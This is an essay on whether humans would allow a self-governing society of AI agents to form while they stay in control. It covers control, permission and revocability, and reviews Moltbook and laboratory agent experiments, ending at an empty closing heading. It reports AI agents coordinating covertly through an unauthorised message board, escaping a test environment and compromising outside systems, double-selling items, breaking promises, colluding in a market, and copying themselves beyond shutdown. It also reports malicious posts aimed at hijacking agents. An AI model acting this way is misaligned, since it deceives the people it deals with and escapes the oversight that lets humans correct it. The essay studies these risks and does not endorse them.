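# Whether humans will allow an autonomous AI society to form while they remain in control

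## What an autonomous AI society would be

An autonomous AI society is a lasting population of AI agents that sets its own goals and rules and can continue without human direction. No such society exists as of late 2026, but a growing number of AI agents buy, sell, write software and exchange messages with one another for human owners. Computer scientists have begun to ask when a population of these agents counts as a society, and lawyers, legislators and philosophers disagree about whether humans should ever let one govern itself.

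That disagreement is about who directs the agents, which is hard to tell from outside. In a delegated population, human owners set the agents' goals and humans write the rules. In an autonomous AI society, agents could trade the same goods and send the same messages without humans setting their goals or writing their rules.

### AI agents and how they interact

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running software, buying services or messaging other agents. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model by itself only produces text, so developers wrap it in software that treats some of its output as commands. For example, when someone asks for a flight to Lisbon under $400, the model outputs a command to search for flights. The software runs the search and returns the results, and the model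 picks a flight or tries other dates. This repeats until the agent books a flight or gives up.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast two that leading companies use. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which assumes a user. Anthropic's covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which concerns control over method. In Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, an agent plans and carries out self-directed actions to achieve goals that humans specify. All these definitions give the agent latitude in how it does something, but none requires it to decide what is worth doing.

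Agents meet because an owner tells one to deal with another, or because their separate tasks bring them into the same environment. Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system and behaved in a way nobody could have predicted by examining them one at a time. One agent asked another to use a contact list that had never existed, and the other created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that the list had been real but was now corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to recover.

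Agents from different companies need a common way to find and instruct each other. Google launched one standard for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and give the first agent a task without a human arranging the handover. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives an example in which every agent works for somebody. A restaurant urgently needs an ingredient, so its agent asks supplier agents for prices and delivery times. A supplier's agent may propose a substitute, and a separate payment protocol supplies proof that someone authorised the purchase.

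### The four properties of an AI agent society

Writers on the subject use "society" loosely. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, apply it to everyday objects that pool what they sense and act together, for instance to notice signs of bullying in a teenager's life. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose a stricter definition. To count as a society, a population of agents must have individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale with complexity. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and argue that no existing system has all four.

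Agents have individualised objectives when each pursues its own interests, or its user's, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. The objectives can be alike, as when a thousand traders all seek profit, but each agent must be able to keep pursuing its own even when doing so hurts the others or the platform. A coding team in which one agent plans a program, another executes the plan and a third reviews the result does not meet this condition. The reviewer may repeatedly reject the executor's work, but both exist to deliver the same program, and neither has anything to gain at the other's expense. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently. Competition, bargaining and cooperation in the game-theoretic sense all require parties with separate stakes.

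Agents that have separate stakes but no common rules are a crowd, not a society. Agents across the open internet may negotiate and trade every day, each for its own user, without sharing a protocol, norms or a way to settle disputes. Lee and colleagues describe a society as having common rules about what members may do, what information they can see, how conflicts end and what follows a violation. They draw on the social-contract tradition of Hobbes and Rousseau, in which accepting common constraints is what makes a society. The line between a crowd and a society may not be sharp, because a crowd might acquire rules without a platform owner setting them up. Gradient Institute describes how agents in open environments could seek out others that follow the same voluntary standards and assemble a common framework as they go.

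Autonomy requires that the agents themselves make most of the decisions. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange don't meet this requirement. They interact at great scale and under strict rules, each for the profit of its own firm, but they execute strategies that the firm's staff wrote in advance, so any pattern in the market traces back to human design choices. Lee and colleagues conclude that if there is a society on the exchange, it is a society of firms. Because they object only to the fixed strategies, a trading agent told to make money and left free to work out how would qualify. They cite experiments in which language-model agents divided up a simulated market although nobody had told them to collude.

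The algorithms would have qualified under a weaker notion of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A program that places orders all day unattended ranks high by that measure.

Lee and colleagues require scale with complexity, meaning large numbers and sustained interaction together, because only then does a population produce patterns that nobody could infer from its individual members. They give no minimum number. Commercial chatbots do not meet this requirement because, although they serve billions of people, the copies form no lasting relationships and do not influence one another over time. Two or three agents haggling over a price do influence one another, but they are too few for communities, cascades of opinion or market swings to form. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*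 (2026), a study of the agent social network Moltbook, found that large-scale interaction and dense connections did not by themselves lead to socialisation, meaning effects of the society on its members.

### A market of shopping agents

A market in which agents shop for their owners comes closer to qualifying. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small real one. The company recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had its Claude model interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking their owners for approval. In a week they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to swap the goods. The agents had individual objectives, a common marketplace and plenty of discretion, but there were only 69 of them, and a week gave them almost no history.

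*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents over 30 days. Each agent had a persona, a stock of goods, a lowest selling price and a buying goal with a maximum price. Agents could rate and report one another, and their commitments carried over from one day to the next. Conflict arose without any instruction to cheat. The platform did not reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer, and in seven-day continuations of the markets, all five models tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Whether this was carelessness or a sales tactic, it shows how an agent serving one user can harm other traders on the same platform.

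If such a market grew to a few million agents and ran for years, it could have all four properties while every member still worked for a human. It could therefore be a complete AI agent society by Lee and colleagues' definition, which allows an agent's objectives to be its user's and an autonomous agent to receive a high-level goal from its user. The definition suits their purposes, because they want to study herding, collusion and the formation of norms, all of which can arise among agents that serve owners. But we cannot tell from the four properties whether a population governs itself.

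### What self-direction adds

The members of a self-directing population choose their own goals, make and change their own rules, and continue without human sponsors. Each of these conditions is harder to define than it sounds.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, distinguish two meanings of the word. An agent may be autonomous to the degree that it can reach its goals without intervention, or only if it generates those goals itself. They prefer the second, stronger meaning and cite the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law". In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define an agent as anything that serves a goal, often somebody else's, so even a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are preferences from which it derives goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of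 robbing a bank.

But a designer can install a motivation. Luck and d'Inverno's own example is a factory robot that can generate the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing before it overheats. Its "achievement" motivation, however, is to fix tyres onto cars, which is the factory's purpose built into the robot. A shopping agent with a standing instruction to keep a household supplied also generates goals all week, such as buying milk on Monday and a water filter on Thursday, but few people would call it self-directing.

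*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies an agent by whether anyone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation for the agent to act on that party's behalf. An agent under a mandate is a delegate, and one without a mandate is autonomous, even if a human originally supplied its goals. This test handles installed motivations well, since humans get their basic drives from evolution and upbringing and can still direct themselves. But it is too broad, because Ferreira counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, although the program chooses only its moves. A better definition would add the choice of goals to the test, so that members of an autonomous AI society take up and abandon goals of their own and no human has the authority to replace those goals.

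Rules raise a similar difficulty, because Lee and colleagues require a society to have rules but leave open who writes them. Experiments they cite show that populations of language-model agents can develop shared conventions without instruction. Shopping agents, for example, might settle into a custom of splitting the difference, but it would last only as long as the platform's operator tolerated it, since the operator can change the software overnight. To make rules in the full sense, agents would need institutions like those *Governance by Design* (2026) lists for agent societies, including a legislature that reaches binding decisions, a constitution with amendment procedures and a court that hears appeals. Even these institutions would give agents little control over their rules if the operator could override their decisions.

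*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor. An autonomous AI society might consist of such agents, or of members that support one another. It could buy electricity and computing from human firms and still be autonomous, just as a town can import food and still govern itself.

An AI population that humans can shut down could also qualify, because it can still direct itself. Ferreira distinguishes an agent's principal, on whose behalf it acts, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, and holds that even an autonomous agent should have an identifiable owner with that power. But to the extent that a population's survival depends on humans choosing to keep paying for it, it falls short of an autonomous AI society.

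### From a delegated market to an autonomous society

A market of AI shopping agents could become an autonomous society in small steps. At the start, each agent acts under a signed and limited permission, as in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. If the owner will not be present to approve a purchase, they approve constraints beforehand, and the merchant and the payment provider check the purchase against them. The specification recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows.

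Owners then widen the instructions from "buy this phone for under $300" to "keep us supplied and sell what we don't use". Permissions carry over from month to month, and agents acquire reputations and regular trading partners. Once there are enough agents, the market meets Lee and colleagues' four conditions. The agents are still a delegated population, because any owner can withdraw or rewrite the instructions at any time.

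Next, the agents begin to choose their own goals. In a small step toward this during Anthropic's experiment, an employee named Mikaela told an agent that it could buy itself one gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. The agent chose the item, but Mikaela had decided to allow a gift and set the price limit, so the purchase stayed within the agent's mandate. Suppose instead that owners let agents keep a share of every sale and spend it without asking. An agent that began by trading groceries starts trading used cameras as well, and eventually trades only cameras. Once the owner can no longer redirect the money or make the agent return to groceries, trading cameras is the agent's own goal.

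The agents could then gain control of the rules. They might vote that the platform should reserve an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer, so that sellers can't promise it twice. Humans govern the market as long as the operator treats the vote as advice, and the agents govern it once the operator has given up the power to refuse the result, reverse it later, or change who may vote.

Owners and the operator pay for the computing until the agents start to cover it from their commissions. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that pay for their own upkeep from wallets to which nobody else has the keys, and that may outlive the people they worked for. Outliving an owner does not make an agent self-directed. An agent that keeps ordering the coffee its dead owner liked has lost its sponsor without acquiring a purpose of its own. It is autonomous by Ferreira's test, since nobody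 holds the mandate any longer, but a market full of such agents would still be carrying out human instructions.

These changes could come in a different order, and any of them could stop halfway. Listings, offers and complaints about late parcels might look the same the day after the agents took over as the day before. Lee and colleagues face a similar problem with Moltbook, where readers cannot tell from public posts alone how far an agent decides for itself and how far its user steers it. To tell a delegated market from an autonomous one, an observer would need to know who can revoke an agent's instructions, who can overrule a vote and whose account pays for the servers.

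## What it means to allow such a society and to remain in control

People can allow only what they could have prevented, so whether humans would allow an autonomous AI society while they remain in control depends on what "control" means. The word covers both a legal right and a practical ability.

### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to stop or direct an AI system. Effective control is the practical ability to do so with consequences people would accept. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction between the right to decide and "real authority", meaning effective control over decisions, and argues that real authority depends on who has the information. A manager may have the right to reject any purchase, but if only the purchasing clerk knows the suppliers, the manager will usually sign what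 the clerk recommends. Real authority also shifts to subordinates when superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and both are likely when software agents make thousands of decisions an hour. One reason to accept the shift is that subordinates with more real authority also show more initiative.

Formal authority can outlast effective control because a legal right lasts until somebody changes the law, while the ability to use it can fade without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a city's water utility hands its electricity purchasing to AI agents. In the first year, staff could take the work back in an afternoon. Five years later, those staff have left and the suppliers deal only with other agents. The city council can still order the agents off, but the pumps might stop if it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes how an organisation may keep the authority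 to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each delegation to an agent can be rational even though together they separate formal authority from effective control. When this happens across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment.

Effective control can also exist where formal authority is doubtful. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The government never stated the legal basis for its order. The order still worked because a single company could cut off access to both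 models and chose to comply.

Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases such as fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with a clear legal right to intervene, though someone could have done so. Cases involving physical harm or systems that act on their own mostly lacked the technical capacity. All these incidents involved harm, so they leave out most systems that somebody stopped in time, and the 80% probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

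How much disruption people would accept in order to intervene is a political judgement, and it can change in a day. A government that would never close a payments market to stop petty fraud might close it to stop an attack on the power grid. Whether people have effective control therefore depends on their reason for using it, and is hard to know in advance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. It describes a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

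### Permission and failure to prevent

Suppose a population of trading agents runs on rented servers. If a regulator licenses the agents, it permits them explicitly. If nobody licenses them, but the regulator knows about them, could shut them down and leaves them alone, it permits them by default. If the regulator orders them shut down and they carry on from servers in another country, it has failed to prevent them but has not permitted them.

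Philosophers who study the difference between doing harm and allowing it also hold that people allow an outcome only if they could have prevented it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people are often responsible for what they allow, such as the death of houseplants they never watered. Allowing can even take an act. In one of the entry's examples, a benefactor lets a starving child die by phoning a lawyer to cancel a regular payment. Similarly, a legislature that repealed a licensing rule would be allowing whatever the rule had prevented. The company that launched the trading agents did more than allow them, because it started them. A developer can therefore create a population that a hosting company permits by default and a government fails to prevent.

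Permission by default is harder to identify when the people who could act don't understand what is happening. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation set up a message board and used it to coordinate. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The company could have halted the tests in May, but it did not know that there was anything to allow. It seems wrong to call this permission, but equally wrong to excuse a company that avoided looking. A reasonable rule is that people permit something by default when they could stop it and either know about it or would know if they made ordinary checks.

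Even people who know about a danger and can easily act may do nothing. Rules require airline pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to research that Perez cites. Humans might likewise not stop an AI society, even if they had the means and a rule required it.

Permission by default can also turn into failure to prevent. If a government leaves an AI population alone for ten years and then finds that it can no longer stop the population, it is no longer allowing it in the eleventh year. But the government did allow the population in the first year, when it still had control, and is partly responsible for what followed.

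### Revocable and irrevocable permission

The clearest example so far of irrevocable permission is Tornado Cash, which is much simpler software than AI agents. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It pools users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. The developers could originally alter its main programs, but in 2020 they gave up that power over at least twenty of them in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion, calls this "an irreversible step" after which no one can reclaim control.

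In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can own or control are not property that it may block. Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court observed that the programs kept operating despite the sanctions.

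A population of AI agents would be harder to put beyond reach in this way. Tornado Cash performs a few fixed operations, whereas AI agents need a great deal of computing, which somebody has to host. Unchangeable code would also be a poor basis for self-government, because the agents couldn't change their own rules any more than humans could. Tornado Cash's token holders can vote on new projects, but neither they nor the Treasury can alter the locked programs.

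An agent population is more likely to become hard to end because too many people depend on it, or because courts have recognised rights that a government cannot easily take away. Ending it also does not undo what it has done. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that completed trades are slow and costly to unwind. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people have meaningful control over decisions with irreversible consequences only if they can step in beforehand.

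### Four cases

Suppose a laboratory runs a million agents in a sealed simulation and lets them choose their goals and write their laws. The laboratory has explicitly permitted this society and can revoke that permission at any time, losing only the experiment. The agents could be autonomous in Lee and colleagues' sense even if the laboratory imposed some rules, although very strict rules could suppress their autonomy. But the society is not fully autonomous, because the laboratory pays for everything. The laboratory's control also depends on keeping the simulation sealed. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Permission to run a simulation does not cover anything that escapes from it.

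A market of privately owned shopping agents could grow until it was too costly to close. Each owner could still switch off their own agent, but none could close the market, and a government with the legal right to close it might find that shops had no other way to order stock. Each owner would have explicitly permitted one agent, but nobody would have decided to permit a market that shops depend on. The market would have been permitted by default, and in practice that permission could no longer be revoked. The agents would still be a delegated population, because their owners set the goals, so humans can lose control of a population even when it has no goals of its own.

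Humans might regain control by moving slowly. Perez describes how operators shut down a chemical plant in a fixed sequence, because cutting the power in the middle of a reaction could cause an explosion or a toxic release. Similarly, a government that could not close the market in a day might be able to close it over two years if it first rebuilt other ways for shops to order.

A self-funding agent that nobody authorised could have permission by default or be impossible to prevent, depending on where it runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes stages in which an agent may first earn enough to pay its bills while still running on one provider's servers. The provider can shut it down by closing the account, however much money it has. If the provider knows what the agent is and keeps taking payment, the agent has permission by default. At a later stage, the agent copies itself to new hosts faster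 than people can remove the copies. No single company or government can then stop it, and those that try and fail have not permitted it.

The same paper suggests that the law could allow authorities to freeze such an agent's funds, but notes that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. A freeze would presumably have to stop the money at an exchange or a supplier. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents identities independent of any human operator and letting them trade in a "permissionless" market, meaning one they can join without anyone's approval. That leaves open whether any government has agreed to the market or could close it. Self-funding would not make an agent self-directing. The agents in *Self-Sovereign Agent* keep the top-level goals that their developers gave them.

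An AI population with a ten-year charter loses its legal permission to operate unless legislators renew it, whereas one with an open-ended licence can continue until they intervene. But an expiry date gives legislators only formal authority. If hospitals depend on the agents by the ninth year, legislators may feel they have no choice but to renew. The charter remains revocable in practice only if people maintain an alternative to the agents and test the shutdown before they need it.

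### Whether a society that humans can end is autonomous

If humans remain in control, an AI society exists only as long as they tolerate it. Its autonomy can therefore seem fictional, and asking whether humans would allow an autonomous AI society can seem contradictory.

However, the power to end something is different from the power to direct it. A city that can demolish a theatre does not choose its plays, but it would in effect choose them if it threatened demolition whenever it disliked one. The theatre might even avoid plays the city could dislike before the city made any threat. How autonomous an AI society could be therefore depends on the grounds on which humans may stop it. If they may stop it only to protect outsiders from serious harm, the agents can set their own goals and rules in everything else. If they may stop it for any reason, the agents can govern themselves only in ways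 that don't displease anyone with the power to stop them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can have it without directly controlling AI systems. Control also comes in levels, and one group can have it while another does not. A country might have no say in what agents trade with one another and still be able to ensure that its citizens have food, heat and working courts. By this definition, a government with a working off switch still lacks control over what matters most to its people if they go hungry whenever it uses the switch.

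Self-governing territories show that autonomy can be real even when a higher power could abolish it. In *United States v. Wheeler* (1978), a member of the Navajo Tribe had pleaded guilty in a tribal court and then faced federal charges over the same incident. The U.S. Supreme Court let the federal case proceed because the tribe had punished him under its own sovereignty, not as an arm of the federal government. It ruled this way even though Congress can take tribal sovereignty away.

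But *Tribal Sovereignty* reproduces an earlier decision that describes the tribes as originally separate nations. According to that decision, conquest and treaties led them to give up complete independence in exchange for federal protection, aid and land. An AI society would have no earlier independence to appeal to, because humans would have built it. Losing self-government would also have different consequences. The people of a territory go on living there under someone else's laws, and they can protest, vote or resist. An AI population on human-owned servers might stop running, although its owners could perhaps store it and start it again.

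A chartered corporation is a closer match in one respect, since a state creates it and sets its terms. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 for fifteen years. The company later raised armies and governed much of India, and the state kept renewing its privileges until the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion. Its history shows that a fixed term may do little to limit an organisation that has made itself useful. But the company acted through people, and its directors sat in London, where Parliament could question them and courts could punish them. An autonomous AI society might have no human directors, in which case the state could not control it by holding individuals responsible.

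### Who decides

Humanity is unlikely to make a single decision about whether to allow an autonomous AI society, because laboratories, cloud providers, agent owners and governments each hold part of the power. Perez notes that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it. One developer and one willing host could therefore start an autonomous population, while preventing one everywhere would require the cooperation of nearly everyone able to host it.

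Anyone arguing that humans will or will not allow an autonomous AI society therefore has to say who would have both the authority and the ability to stop it, and whether those people would authorise it or knowingly leave it alone. They also have to say whether those people could still end it if they changed their minds, how long they would have to do so, and what they would lose by ending it.

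## What existing populations of AI agents show

The largest population of AI agents that the public can watch is on Moltbook, an internet forum that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Under the site's rules, agents can post, comment and vote, but humans can only read. Within days, accounts had founded a religion, debated whether agents are conscious and called for the end of humanity. Elon Musk described the site as "the very early stages of the singularity". Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this humans were responsible for. Laboratory experiments are much smaller, but they give better evidence of what agents do without direction, because the experimenters know what they told the agents.

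### How agents join and post

To enrol an agent on Moltbook, its owner tells it to read a file of instructions on the forum's website. The agent signs up and sends back a link, and the owner posts on X to prove ownership, according to the sign-up steps that the programmer Simon Willison recorded. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model access to the files and programs on its owner's computer. Every few hours OpenClaw activates the agent, which reads the forum, decides whether to write anything and goes idle again.

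Owners shape what their agents will write before the agents join. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the files in which an owner sets out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and what it should remember between sessions. Agents often write about being agents. The most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments in the first two weeks was how to keep memories between sessions.

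A person can also post without using an agent. Each agent has a key, a password-like code that its software uses to reach the forum, and anyone with the key can post under the agent's name. In February Moltbook introduced a puzzle in scrambled text that a language model can solve faster than a human, but a person can give the puzzle to a model and then post whatever they like. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that used automated posting, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

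### How many agents and how many owners

Moltbook's registration figures are almost useless as a measure of its population. On 31 January, three days after the launch, the security company Wiz warned Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how fast someone could register agents, so a simple program could have added millions. A few people may have registered most of the agents, in which case the typical owner had far fewer than 88.

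By 6 June Moltbook listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them as human-verified. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June and found that 181,585 agents had written them. Only 30,076 of those agents, roughly one in a hundred of all those registered, had been on the forum for at least 15 days, posted on a fairly regular schedule and written at least ten items. The collection probably missed some activity because Moltbook restricted access to its data after 10 February.

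### Whether agents or people wrote the posts

A person may write a Moltbook post word for word, tell an agent what to post about, or give the agent a personality and leave the rest to it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that too many comments arrived too quickly for people to have written everything. His own agent wrote similar comments when asked to take part. This is good evidence that language models produced most of the text, but it doesn't show how much a person contributed to any one post, and Alexander accepts that a human may have started any particularly interesting post.

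The posts that made Moltbook famous are the most suspect. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* found that many of the most popular posts on X about the site were fakes. Imas, of the University of Chicago's business school, told DW that a few Moltbook posts led back to people marketing products.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows OpenClaw's schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person who prompts an agent on a whim will produce a burst of posts and then a long gap. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their average length, so a score near zero means regular posting and a score above 1 means very uneven posting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first fourteen days, Li classed the 15.3% that scored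 below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

These percentages are less informative than they look. OpenClaw lets an agent decide at each waking whether to post, and an agent that posts on a random half of its wakings would score about 0.7, which Li counts as ambiguous. The test therefore probably misses many agents that nobody was prompting. It would also count a person's script as autonomous if the script posted advertisements every four hours. Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's key. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular ones, and Li infers that people came back first. But Li contradicts this when explaining a high share of regular accounts over the following days, saying that scheduled agents needed no help from their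 owners and came back before them.

Li also traced six famous themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly regular account. But the timing test could classify only four of the six originators, and four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would have about an even chance of including no regular one. Other evidence is stronger. Calls for the end of humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, which suggests that a few people had been keeping the theme going. The habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook itself, which suggested in its instruction file that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

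Even when a model writes the text, a person may have decided that it should be written. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on 5 February. When these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one person was probably running all four with a script.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, most of whom said they supplied material and a general direction. One owner's agent described the arrangement as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". Owners also kept intervening. One told an agent to focus on the cost of food, then broadened its topic to finance when it became repetitive. In a survey of 53 owners, 50 had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. The survey covered only owners of agents whose posts stood out, so these owners may be unusually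 attentive.

An agent that stops following its owner may be following a stranger's instructions rather than directing itself. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to make agents install untrusted software or run commands on their owners' computers.

### Moltbook and the four properties

Lee and colleagues argue that Moltbook has both scale and complexity, but they find only limited evidence that its agents have individualised objectives and autonomy. Objectives are hard for them to assess because outsiders cannot see the prompts and incentives behind the agents. Lai and colleagues uncovered some of these by interviewing owners. One owner used an agent to promote a professional platform, another wanted investment ideas, and a third deliberately gave his agent no task so that he could see what it would do. These objectives are separate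 and can conflict, since agents promoting different things compete for attention. But where one person runs hundreds of agents for a single purpose, those agents should together count as one member, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues count a coding team as one.

Moltbook's operator writes its rules. One agent started a board called The Claw Republic and published a manifesto for what it called the first government of Moltbook's agents. Other agents can ignore the manifesto without consequence, but the operator could cut off every agent at once by resetting their keys.

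Many of Moltbook's agents probably decide for themselves what to write, which is enough to make them autonomous under Lee and colleagues' definition. Nobody can say how many, because the site doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

Lee and colleagues credit AI agent populations with too much complexity, which by their own account requires sustained interaction. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% on human social networks. Nearly 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* adds that agents did not adjust their writing in response to feedback, and that no agent stayed influential for long. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that Moltbook's overall statistics resemble those of human forums in several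 ways. For example, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades with time. But readers with limited attention browsing a ranked list of posts could produce those patterns even if no two agents ever formed a relationship.

Moltbook's agents change over time, mostly by becoming more repetitive. Lai and colleagues measured how far apart texts are in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Posts by the same agent in the same week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for posts by the same Reddit user, and the agents' figure fell by about 0.013 a week over their first month. Agents' similarity to one another rose much less, which suggests that learning to talk alike doesn't explain most of the change. However, of the 50 owners who answered a question about other agents' reactions, 34 believed these had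 influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. The owners' impressions are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that feedback had no effect, although that finding comes from the site's first weeks.

### Conventions and trade in controlled experiments

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (*Science Advances*, 2025) tested whether a population of language-model agents can agree on a convention without a leader. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the agents were otherwise alike and could choose between two competing conventions, much as drivers can keep to the left or to the right. They settled on one by interacting with each other. The population also developed a strong collective bias, even when the individual agents had none. A regulator who tested each agent separately before admitting it to a population could therefore miss a bias that appears only in the group.

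The researchers limited what could emerge by supplying the conventions the agents could choose from. The agents agreed on one, but they did not have to notice that they needed a convention, and none had interests of its own that one convention served better than the other.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put more at stake for agents. They built 24 small worlds, each with six identical agents running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, and ran each world for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a small amount each time it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn more only by solving computer-security puzzles. Three puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker confirmed the answers. Agents could send messages, give energy away, vote and stand for office. The researchers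 did not tell them to cooperate, keep promises or share.

In the twelve worlds of the main experiment, agents made 86 gifts or loans of energy. Thirty-four went to agents that had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. Agents in two of the worlds made no transfers, although they had the same tools. Agents also traded votes for work. One agent asked another for its vote and promised it one of the three puzzles in return, but after winning the election it gave the puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

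The power to assign work affected the agents more than the title of leader did. In six of the twelve worlds, the elected agent assigned the puzzles. The other six held the same elections, but a computer assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for access to puzzles and for energy, which are 0 when everyone has the same amount and approach 1 when one member has everything. Inequality was 0.085 higher in the worlds where leaders assigned the puzzles, and leaders gave themselves more of the work. But those worlds also had fewer days on which puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time an agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter on average. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only six worlds in each group.

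How often the agents gave each other energy also depended on whether they could run out of it. In four further worlds, the researchers still displayed energy balances but removed all their consequences. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in the comparable worlds, because no agent could run out and need rescuing. The agents still competed for office almost every day and made 36 promises of access to puzzles. By contrast, deleting the instruction to survive while keeping the energy charges made little difference to how often agents rescued one another.

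Zhang and Shang conclude that economic behaviour can emerge among agents without anyone prescribing it. The researchers had supplied the currency, the work, the elections and the office, and the agents worked out how to use these to lend, rescue and bargain. They may have been repeating familiar patterns, because language models learn from human writing that includes many loans and broken campaign promises. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, in which the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. This is weak evidence that agents need productive work before they will trade, because it was a single run and it ended when the agents used up a quota of model calls while they still had energy.

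In the main experiment, the agents did not support themselves either, but lived mainly on their makers' initial grant. They earned a total of 944 units, about a third of the 2,736 they started with, and were active for only 44% of the days they could have been. Because the researchers set the charges and rewards, these results don't show whether agents could support themselves in the real economy.

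### Whether an AI society exists yet

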